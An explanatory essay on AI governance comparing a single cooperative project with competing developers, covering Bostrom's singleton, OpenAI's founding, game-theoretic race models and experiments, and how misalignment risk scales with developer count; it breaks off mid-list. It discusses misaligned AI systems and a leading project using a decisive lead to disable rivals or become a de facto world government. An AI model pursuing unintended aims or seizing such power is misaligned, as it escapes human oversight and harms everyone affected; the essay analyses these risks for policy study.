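# One Cooperative Project or Competing Developers: Who Should Build Transformative AI

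## What a single cooperative project would be

People who expect AI to transform society disagree about who should build it. Some want a single cooperative project, because rivals in a race may neglect safety. Others want several competing organisations, because a lone project would hold too much power and few outsiders could catch its mistakes. Many proposals fall between the two, and people often use the same words for quite different arrangements.

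*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Frontier AI* means the most capable models at a given time, transformative or not. A *single project* is one organisation, or one jointly governed programme, that is the only developer of the most advanced AI in a stated area, which may be a country, an alliance or the world. *Competing developers* build frontier AI separately and gain by being ahead of one another. A developer's *lead* is how far ahead of the next developer it is, measured in time. The *steward* is whoever decides how to build, release and use transformative AI, and whom others expect to make those decisions for their benefit.

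Two dangers arise under every arrangement. One is *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The other is theft of the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them has the model. Many writers on the subject use "AGI", artificial general intelligence, to mean roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, or "superintelligence" to mean AI that goes far beyond that.

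A single project is cooperative if its members join by agreement and share in the decisions and the gains. A government that seized every AI company on its territory would have a single project, but hardly a cooperative one.

### Where the idea came from

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) borrowed a term from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member, to describe a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could fend off any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The definition is broad enough to cover a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere had adopted and enforced. People inside a singleton could still pursue as many different aims as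 they do in a liberal democracy. Bostrom was interested in singletons because they could all solve global coordination problems, and he listed dangerous arms races first among these. He also noted the drawback that a bad singleton, unlike a bad state, has no neighbours to overtake it or take in its emigrants.

Nine years later Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, applied the idea to AI development. He asked whether one project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough to let it dominate the world, and use it to form a singleton. He then discussed collaboration as a way to reduce competition beforehand. On his account, a race begins as soon as one project fears that another will overtake it, whether or not the other exists. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to one. Collaboration, he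 thought, would reduce haste, allow more investment in safety, make violent conflict less likely, help teams share ideas about controlling the AI, and probably spread the gains more widely.

The collaboration he had in mind could range from teams pooling their work, to companies merging or investing in one another, to states joining a big international project. He thought the international project would have to be "an extremely tightly controlled joint enterprise" rather than open academic science, perhaps with its scientists physically isolated and able to reach the outside world only through one vetted channel.

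Bostrom also distinguished the people who build the system from those who control whether, how and when it gets built. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the atomic bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators. The US military controlled them under the direction of the government, which answered to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. At the other extreme, he wrote, all of humanity, through the United Nations General Assembly, could sponsor a project that employs one scientist. How cooperative a project is depends on how many people have a say in its aims, and the size of its staff is a very poor guide to that.

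He stopped short of calling for such a project at once. Although every developer has a selfish reason to agree to share early on, when nobody knows who will win, few people at that stage take the prospect seriously enough to sign anything. A joint effort might also bring the dangerous technology sooner. For the time being he proposed only a moral norm, which he called the common good principle: whoever develops superintelligence should do it for everyone's benefit and follow ethical ideals that many people hold. A company could honour it and still make money, for example by keeping all profits up to some enormous ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and promising to distribute anything above that to everyone.

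Bostrom distinguished a single project to build AI from a "singleton", a single power that rules afterwards. Several nations could build superintelligence jointly without giving the project any mandate to govern, leaving the world as divided as before. A singleton could also arise without cooperation, if one competitor won outright and disabled the rest. It is less certain that the two would stay separate in practice. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle advanced AI, considers the possibility in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. This would require a large "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the improvement of AI.

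The other origin usually given for the idea is the founding of OpenAI. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company with no need to earn a financial return. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who signed the announcement, wrote that once human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution able to put "a good outcome for all" ahead of its own interest, and they hoped OpenAI would become that institution. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and others committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. OpenAI would share any patents with the world and encourage its researchers to publish their work.

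The founders wanted OpenAI to be a leading institution that collaborated freely with others, so this is a plan for a steward but not for a single project. They also wanted the technology itself in many hands. The press release, which Conn (2015) reproduced on the day in *OpenAI Announced*, has AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same phrase. The copy on OpenAI's website now has "as possible" in place of "as is possible safely". The original wording left the steward room to hold something back on grounds of safety. OpenAI later set up what it called a "capped-profit" company to raise capital.

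### Four ways in which projects differ

A project may be exclusive or one among several. According to Forethought, most proposals for an international project require all frontier development to happen inside it. In Bostrom's looser version, many countries would back one project so generously that it would probably finish first, especially if any rival had to stay small to avoid detection. A project can also be exclusive over only some capabilities. One of the Forethought notes proposes limiting only the most dangerous ones, above all AI's ability to do AI research, and promoting helpful ones such as forecasting. Its author is unsure whether that is technically feasible.

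Projects also differ in how much of the world they cover. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers only a merger of Western efforts. Such a project would have no Western competitor but would still compete with China, so calling a project "single" means little without naming the area it covers. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States and its allies that would start with a pilot, later absorb the remaining projects, and finally reach agreements with adversaries.

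Ownership may be public, corporate or mixed. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, chose a public-private partnership over two alternatives, a megaproject run by Big Tech and one run by a single state. He expected cost to narrow the choice to these three. If the trends of 2024 continued, the largest training run of 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment, which almost no company could raise. Ownership does not determine the number of projects. Forethought points out that a government can be deeply involved through defence contracts and partnerships while several developers continue their work.

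Finally, a joint body may build frontier AI or confine itself to safety. Besides the partnership, Belfield describes an International AI Agency, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, which would develop safeguards and monitor compliance. Forethought sketches an intermediate option, in which a central project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first and broadest stage of making a model. It would then have to share models close to the best available with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. A body that did only safety research could be useful to everyone, but it falls outside the definition of a single project because developers would still compete as before.

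| Proposal | Exclusive? | Area | Ownership | Builds frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at its founding | No | None claimed | Private non-profit | Yes, as an aim |
| Bostrom's joint project of states | Not necessarily | Many countries, up to all | States | Yes |
| Forethought's single Western project | Yes, within the West | The West | Left open, with close ties to the US government | Yes |
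| Belfield's partnership | Yes, in its later phases | The US and its allies | Mixed | Yes |
| Belfield's International AI Agency | Does not apply | International | States | No |

### Hard cases

Whether there is a single project depends on who is trying to build frontier AI, not on whose model is currently best. If one company is far ahead of all the others, the definition read literally makes it a single project, since it alone has the most advanced AI. That reading is wrong because the others are still building towards the same goal and the company gains by staying ahead of them.

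A competing developer can still become the only one that matters if its lead is large enough. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, the point after which the AI itself does most of the work of improving the AI. It then takes three more months to reach strong superintelligence. Its nearest rival starts six months later. The leader finishes in month twelve, and the rival reaches its own crossover only in month fifteen. Although the two projects overlap for six months, the leader has three months in which it could shut the rival down. This depends on the assumption that progress speeds up at the end, because with steady progress six months would be an ordinary lead.

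A state programme that hires several companies could be either a single project or a group of competing developers. If the government buys a separate model from each contractor, and each keeps its own weights and hopes to win the next contract by having the better system, the contractors are competing developers. If one authority pools the computing power and the weights, and decides what to train and what to release, the programme is a single project, whoever pays the engineers. Forethought notes that teams inside a single project may still race each other.

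Developers that share safety standards are still competitors, but they are harder to classify if somebody can enforce those standards. For a world with several projects, one option Forethought suggests is a central body that must approve the training of any significantly more capable model. Several developers would still build AI, but one body would control the pace. If this arrangement covered the whole world, it might count as a singleton even without a single project, because Bostrom's possible forms of singleton include a strong set of global norms with effective enforcement.

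A merger between two of five developers is a form of cooperation that Bostrom lists, but it leaves four developers that each still gain by being ahead. If the two were the only frontier developers in their country, the merger would leave that country with a single project, but international competition would continue.

### The field in December 2026

No single project exists. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among publicly available models on 3 December, with a score of 368 on an index built for comparisons over time. Anthropic's American competitors include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The Chinese developers include Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook models from the other two when it launched in October, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen,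 2026). The leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before; the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates of the Chinese lag are longer. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how an earlier Kimi model had cast doubt on the common estimate of six to twelve months. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap might widen to as much as nine months, with export controls on chips adding to the pressure. These figures cover different models and tests, so they do not show a trend.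 They also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with those.

### Who wants what

The main positions, as their holders put them between 2014 and 2026:

- Developers should collaborate broadly, and build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity (Bostrom).
- The United States and its allies should build frontier AI together with companies, in a joint project that could be safer and more legitimate than one run by Big Tech or by a single state (Belfield).
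- If there is to be an international project, the United States should lead it day to day and give other countries a real say over a small number of decisions, on the model of the satellite organisation Intelsat; this is a tentative best guess in the series from Forethought.
- Merging the Western projects into one would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power, though Forethought calls this judgement very uncertain.
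- American companies should stay separate and slow down together, even if no deal with China is possible, according to tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*.
- The state should take over the AI companies, as the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, demands.
- The public should own part of the companies, an idea to which both President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders are open, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported.
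- Policymakers should stop reasoning about AI by analogy with nuclear weapons, the complaint of Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

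## Competition and the neglect of safety

The central argument for a single project has four steps:

1. Making AI safe costs time, or resources that would buy time.
2. Developers who fear losing to a rival will not pay that cost.
3. A single project has no such rival.
4. So a single project will build AI more safely than competing developers would.

In this argument, competition leads developers to neglect safety even if none of them is reckless. Each may want safe AI and be ready to take every precaution if the others do too. But each also fears that a less careful rival will finish first, so it skips some precautions, its rivals do the same, and all of them end up less careful than any of them wanted. This is called a *race to the bottom*. The argument can fail at any step. Precautions may take little time or money, rivals may have their own reasons to be careful, a cooperative project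 may have rivals that its founders overlooked, and a developer without rivals may still be careless.

### What safety costs

When a developer holds back a finished model for three months of tests, the delay is easy to see. Safety research has a less visible drawback, because it needs the same chips as everything else the developer does. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a developer's computing power between serving customers, improving its models and making them safer, so using more for one leaves less for the other two.

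In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) argues that politicians and companies exaggerate how much safety rules hamper developers. He writes that companies report smoother development under well-designed rules, and that clear rules spare them the paralysis of uncertain liability. He compares AI rules with environmental standards, which in his view created Tesla and BYD rather than killing the car industry. He also notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment, and this makes it weaker evidence about AI. A carmaker delayed a few months by an emissions standard loses some sales, but many people believe that whoever comes second in AI could lose everything, and a developer who believes this will find even a small delay hard to accept. Clear rules also don't shorten a test that has to run for three months.

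### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up for fear of losing a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and only that team builds its AI. The AI works as intended with probability *s*, the winner's level of precautions, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

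A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, while an *e* of 1 means that a rival's safe and successful AI is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader has 0.9 and the runner-up 0.6. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses *s*, a runner-up that overtakes can therefore expect slightly less than *s* − 0.3, and one that stays behind can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking does not pay as long as *s* − 0.3 is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means as long as *s* is no more than 0.3/*e*. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up, so in general

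*s* = min(1, gap/*e*),

where the gap is its advantage in capability. In the example, with *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With *e* = 0.5 it chooses 0.6 and the chance is 40%. The leader would like to be safer in both cases, but the runner-up would then cut its own precautions and win.

To calculate the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues let each team draw its capability at random from a range, with every value equally likely. On a range from 0 to 1, two teams are on average 1/3 apart. With enmity (*e*) set at 1, the leader's safety therefore averages 1/3, and the expected risk of disaster is 2/3. With five teams, the top two are on average 1/6 apart, and the risk is 5/6. If enmity between two teams is halved, the leader's safety doubles, up to the maximum of 1, and the risk falls to 5/12, or about 0.42.

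The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that do not even know that. Its formulas give these risks for the same range:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Its own capability | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
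| Everyone's capability | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

In every column the teams are safest when they know nothing about who is ahead. Such a team is probably well ahead or well behind, so it has to assume that a small cut in safety will probably not change who wins. The cut helps only if the race happens to be nearly tied, but it makes a disaster more likely whenever the team wins. If teams can see that they are nearly tied, each keeps cutting safety to get ahead of the others until hardly any is left. Teams that can see a wide gap take more precautions, but not enough to make up for this. With *e* = 1 the leader needs an advantage of a full point before it takes every precaution, and on this range that practically never happens.

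Depending on the race, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own. In the table, public knowledge is no riskier than private knowledge, and sometimes somewhat safer. Public knowledge is riskier when skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less, which the model represents by a wider range of capabilities. With two teams, *e* = 1 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, the risk is zero if teams know no one's capability, even their own, 1/3 if each knows only its own, and 5/12 if all capabilities are public.

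Adding teams nearly always raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. When capabilities range from 0 to 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Armstrong and colleagues thought that dividing teams would help only in such special circumstances, and that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to influence their number.

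Racing leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with a formula for each team's expected payoff, which is 1/6 for two teams with *e* = 1. If both teams could bind themselves to full safety, the more capable one would still win, and each would expect 1/2. A windfall clause is a promise to share very high profits, like the one Bostrom suggested. Such a promise would lower *e* in the model, because a team that gets part of the winnings has less to fear from losing.

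The paper does not treat the case of a lone team, but the result follows from the payoffs. A lone team's expected payoff is *s*, so it chooses *s* = 1 and the risk is zero. With *e* = 1, going from five teams to two lowers the risk only from 5/6 to 2/3, while going from two to one lowers it to zero. So in this model most of the benefit of merging comes from the last merger.

That result depends on what the model leaves out. The only disadvantage of safety in the model is a worse position in the race, so a team without rivals loses nothing by being perfectly safe. The model omits pressure from investors, other reasons to hurry, outside competitors, and the possibility that a team biased in favour of its own work might misjudge how safe it is. The paper shows how rivalry can make developers less safe, but it assumes that they would be safe without rivalry.

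### Later models

In Armstrong's race, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept the rest of the set-up for two competing states but made a higher score improve the odds of winning instead of guaranteeing it. A number they call decisiveness sets how strongly the odds favour the leader. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and a 95% chance if it is 10. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then improves the odds a lot. They also found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, and that states do better knowing how far apart they are when luck matters a lot.

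Teams in these models choose their safety once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances steadily on its own. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability increases and less as its rival's does.

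What the firms do then depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, racing by both firms is no longer stable, and they can settle into a pattern in which the leader stops and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Rivals who fear losing may therefore still invest in safety if they fear disaster enough. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about profit; firms that also cared about harm to others would hold back sooner.

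This paper's view of information differs from Armstrong's. If a firm can hide new capabilities before deploying them, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This makes it more tempting to break away, so restraint is harder to maintain. In Armstrong's race, by contrast, a team that learns its rival's capability can only use the knowledge to decide how many corners to cut on safety.

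*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that a catastrophe would hurt every competitor no matter who caused it, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares being first with being second, leaving only the fear of being beaten. This is right to the extent that a developer's own restraint doesn't affect the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint makes a big difference because there are only two firms and the danger comes from the more advanced one. A developer that stopped while five others continued at the same level would reduce the danger much less.

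*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing increases the danger to the racer itself and makes its opponent more likely to race. If these effects are large enough, racing is not in a developer's own interest. How large they are is an empirical question that cannot be answered from a payoff table.

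The rivals' hostility can also matter. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that must decide whether to use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. In this model, a moderately hostile state that is behind holds off unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the result more generally, saying that a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. In Armstrong's model, a larger gap always lowers the risk, because the team that is behind gives up as soon as overtaking is no longer worthwhile.

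*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, AGI arrives sooner and the risk of disaster rises. Once the market is large enough, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain why heads of AI companies keep investing billions while warning, perhaps sincerely, of catastrophe.

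In this model, giving firms more resources always speeds up AGI but does not always raise the risk. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer, since firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed. A government that restricted computing power to slow everyone down in such a market could therefore raise the risk.

Gan's model is the most ambitious attempt to quantify an AI race. It covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for improving their models. Slower progress gives safety researchers time to learn, but a lab that moves faster earns profits sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize, while bearing only part of the harm its extra speed may cause.

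| Who sets the pace | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule that maximises the labs' joint profit | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the importance of arriving early so that three labs would race as fast as in that example. The other figures depend heavily on these choices. Halving the importance of arriving early makes three labs slow down and gives a risk of 49%, while doubling it gives a risk of 81%.

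Gan also separates two reasons for haste. Each lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and the labs compete for the prize. Without the competition, the risk with three labs would drop from 75% to 12%. If the labs still competed but each took full account of the danger from its own research, the risk would drop to 33%. Each cause strengthens the other, so their shares depend on which one he removes first. Averaged over both orders, competition accounts for about 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

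In all these models, rivalry can make developers neglect safety, especially when they are close together and a small lead is worth a lot. The models differ on whether the rivals can stop themselves. None of them contains data on what AI developers have done, though *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* mentions that several prominent safety researchers left leading AI companies in 2024, some of them from OpenAI's "superalignment" team, and complained that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. Their complaints are consistent with a race to the bottom, but also with a company that had no close rival and wanted the revenue.

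### Experiments with race games

The closest thing to a direct test is an online experiment with ordinary people, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Of the 471 participants recruited, 340 finished. They played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. The game is based on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who skip safety procedures save money and move faster over many rounds.

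In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the players split them if they were tied. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that differed between groups.

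Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions held. People facing a maximum risk of 90% played Unsafe no less often than people facing 60%, and their appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict how they played. A difference between groups appeared only when the researchers added a third group with a maximum risk of 10%.

They then looked for other patterns and found that players copied each other. In their simpler regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. This fits a race to the bottom, in which one competitor's corner-cutting leads the other to cut corners too. The effect that gives the paper its title has weaker support. In the fullest analysis, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both had played Safe, but this effect is only just statistically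 significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant (*p* = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. By contrast, players who had chosen Unsafe tended to choose it again if they were ahead. The researchers had not planned these analyses, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the results.

Even a solid result would be weak evidence about a single project, because everyone in the experiment had a rival. Without a group who played alone, nobody can tell how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher pay in every round. The danger also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas in the argument for a single project, a disaster hurts everyone, including careful developers. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that direct evidence is limited. Older contest experiments show that people often take more risks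 when the winner takes nearly everything or when they are unlikely to win, but the effect varies with the details of the contest, and few of these experiments resemble a race to develop a technology.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and a version for three to five players. Adding players had no consistent effect. Behaviour differed between models, even those that chose Unsafe equally often overall. The researchers had first checked whether the models understood the game, and found that a model could recite the rules but still lose track of the score or miscalculate what a choice would earn. Changing only the labels for the two choices could also change how a model played. These results are a warning about using language models as stand-ins for people in such experiments, and are almost no evidence of how AI companies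 behave.

### The race to the top

Competition may also lead developers to improve their safety practices, when staff, customers or regulators reward them for it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls this the *race to the top*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then making other companies want to copy it. He stresses that he does not mean building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI.

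Amodei's main example is hiring. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of a particular practice it is known for. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei sees something similar happen at times with customers and the media. Published safety techniques also let other companies improve without inventing anything.

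In Armstrong's race, each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by a full unit. If visible safety attracts engineers good enough to recover half of that lost speed, the runner-up has to cut its safety twice as far to overtake, so the leader can be twice as safe. With two teams and *e* = 1, the risk falls from 2/3 to 5/12, the same improvement as from halving enmity. If the engineers made up for all the lost speed, no team would have any reason to skimp on safety.

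No one has measured how large the effect is. Amodei runs a company that justifies its existence by the race to the top, and he gives no example of a practice that spread through hiring and no count of companies that changed. His account is plausible for practices that job candidates can see and care about. But candidates can hardly compare how much computing power two companies devote to safety research, or how long each tested its latest internal model. Forethought makes a similar point about customers, who reward safer systems only if they want them and can tell which systems are safer.

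Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, and sees the race to the top as a way to counteract it. He also admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. So a company that wants others to adopt better practices has to keep up with them in capability, which adds to the competitive pressure it hopes to reduce.

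Still, a merger would end whatever race to the top exists among developers. Competitors have an incentive to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible. A single project would have neither incentive, and this loss reduces the net benefit of merging.

### Regulation instead of a merger

If developers neglect safety because any one that is careful alone will fall behind, a rule that binds all of them would also solve the problem. This would be a smaller step than a merger, and Forethought thinks it quite feasible for companies in the West. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that a firm can support regulation out of self-interest, because a constraint on every firm relieves the pressure to keep pace.

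Limiting capability research may reduce risk more than requiring safety work. Gan tested a requirement that every lab put 25% of its computing power into safety, five times as much as in his basic case. The labs responded by taking more computing power away from their customers and raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%, much less than it would have fallen with the same safety work at the old speed. A common limit on capability research lowered it to 6%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, will not slow the race. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties.

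Under Gan's common rule, the labs keep their own staff and models and still compete for the prize, but none can improve its chances by hurrying. In this model, a binding rule therefore brings the same benefits that a single project would bring by removing the race. Anyone who prefers the single project has to argue that a merger is easier to achieve than such a rule, or harder to cheat on. Cheating is a serious worry because each lab would gain by speeding up again, which is why Gan expects little from promises that do not bind everyone.

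He describes another way to remove the race that sounds like the opposite of a tightly controlled project. If every lab published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead of the others, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research to themselves, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

### Rivals that remain

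A merger ends competition only among the developers that join it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) fear the same race to the bottom between the United States and China that others fear between companies. A rival can provoke a race even when it is not close to succeeding, as the Allies' mistaken fear of a German atomic bomb shows. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

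Teams inside the project would probably also compete for computing power, for credit and to have their own design chosen as the final one. A team that expects to lose its chips to another has some of the same reasons to skip a test as a company that expects to lose its customers. This rivalry is less dangerous than a race between companies, partly because the teams have less to lose. Members of the losing team keep their jobs and share in the success, which in Armstrong's terms means a low *e*. The head of the project can also impose one safety standard on all the teams, which no company can do to its competitors, but this works only if the head can see what each team is doing and is not in a hurry too. Forethought concludes that a single Western project would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by a lot, because the alternative might be several well-regulated projects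 with some race to the top among them.

A developer without rivals could still hurry. Gan's formula gives a lone lab the same pace as the common rule, since it has no one to take the prize from. At that pace, the lab would use 0.06% of its computing power for capability research and take almost six years to do what three racing labs do in 18 months. Few governments or investors would accept that. If they allowed a delay of at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe in the model would be 47%, nearly two thirds of what it is in the race.

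## How the number of developers changes the risk of one going wrong

Suppose no developer is in a hurry. Each takes every precaution it knows of and still has a small chance of building a misaligned system by mistake. If one such system is enough to cause a catastrophe, every additional developer adds to the danger, however careful it is. A limit on how fast anyone could develop AI would end a race, but it would not remove the added risk of having several developers.

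### The arithmetic

If *n* developers each fail with probability *p*, independently of one another, they all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 5% and five developers, this comes to about 23%. But failures may have a common cause, such as a hidden flaw in a method that everyone uses. If the five always fail or succeed together, the risk stays at 5%. The middle column below assumes that half of each developer's risk comes from a cause that would make them all fail at once.

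| Developers, each with a 5% risk | Independent failures | Half the risk shared | Failures coincide fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 5% |

These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows how likely any developer is to fail. On these figures, a single project is riskier than five developers that fail independently only if its own risk exceeds about 23%. That threshold falls to 14% if half the risk is shared, and to 5% if the developers' failures coincide fully. A lone project might well be riskier than the average competitor, for instance because nobody outside it can correct its mistakes.

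In the formula, the risk depends on the number of risky systems, and one organisation can build many of them. A single project that trained five systems would run the same risk as five companies that trained one each, if its systems differed from one another as much as theirs. In an online comment criticising Forethought's paper on a single Western project, a reader compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn in which some balls are deadly. He wanted somebody to inspect each ball carefully, use the good ones for research that improves the odds, and draw again only when confident. One authority can do this more easily than five companies because it can stop all development after a bad sign. Merging the companies doesn't bring this benefit if the merged project trains as many systems without waiting to inspect each one.

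### The unilateralist's curse

Developers also make decisions that affect everyone, such as whether to publish the weights of a powerful model. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take such a step alone. The members judge the step separately and make honest mistakes in both directions. Whoever has the most favourable opinion goes ahead, so the group takes harmful steps too often even though no member is selfish or biased. This *unilateralist's curse* resembles the winner's curse in auctions. As Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

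The curse is a different problem from independent technical failures. It would arise even if all the developers had identical systems, because they could still disagree about what to do with them.

Suppose a step has a true value of −1, so it does harm, and errors in judging it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If one person can take the step, the chance that they do is 16%. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

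Bostrom and colleagues give an example from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a chain reaction in uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and chose to tell no one. Others may have noticed the same thing and also kept quiet. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

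Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy:

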